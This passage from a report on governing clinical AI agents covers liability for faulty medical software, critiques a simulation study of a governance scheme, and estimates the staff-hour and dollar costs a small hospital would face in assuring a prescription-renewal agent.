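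Few courts have ruled on clinical AI, but a federal appeals court considered a claim about ordinary software in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022). A patient in Virginia suffered brain damage after an operation when he didn't get the continuous oxygen monitoring his surgeon had meant to order through Cerner's software. The court let the claim against Cerner over the software's design proceed, even though a clinician had placed the order. In the EU, a new directive treats software as a product, so injured people don't have to prove its maker was careless. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

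It seems most sensible to assign liability to whoever could have prevented the error. The clinic would bear most of it for the laboratory code, and the supplier would bear most of it if an unannounced update had made the agent ignore test results. Contracts can set this out in advance, along with who keeps the logs and who pays for an investigation, so that the clinic and the supplier don't each wait for the other to act. These contracts can't take away a patient's right to sue.

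### What assurance costs

Claims about how much harm a governance scheme prevents need careful reading. In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) simulated three imaginary hospitals and reported that their own scheme cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, and that it also outperformed a generic risk-management scheme. But they had assumed that their scheme would detect 78% to 92% of problems and the generic one 25% to 50%, so theirs was bound to do better. Running the simulation thousands of times made the result statistically significant but did not test the assumptions. The scheme's checklist is still useful, especially its counts of agents with no named owner and of days taken to cancel a retired agent's access.

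The nearest real figures on cost come from Shah and colleagues. Computing cost about $3,600 for each version of Hyperscribe they tested, while clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the marking criteria. Their figures imply a rate of about $100 an hour. A small hospital with one renewal agent and 100 fixed cases might need this in its first year:

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians write marking criteria for each of 100 cases, at 17.7 minutes each | 59 |
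| Read 200 renewals a month, at 106 seconds each | 71 |
| Phone 30 patients a month, at 10 minutes each | 60 |
| Check the results of four updates | 20 |
| Named lead, three hours a week for 50 weeks | 150 |
| Drills and investigations | 40 |
| **Total** | **400** |

That is about $40,000 of staff time, plus less than $2,000 for computing. If the agent handles 80 requests a day that would each take a pharmacist 106 seconds, it saves about 590 hours over 250 working days. After subtracting the staff time, the hospital is left with 190 hours, worth $19,000, from which it must still pay the supplier.

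A hospital with a fifth as many requests would save only 118 hours, but most of the assurance work would stay the same, so the agent would take more time than it saved. Small hospitals could share test cases and a named lead with their neighbours, though each would still have to check its own data connections and read some of its own cases. A hospital that can't manage that would do better to choose a use that needs less checking, such as filling cancelled appointments.
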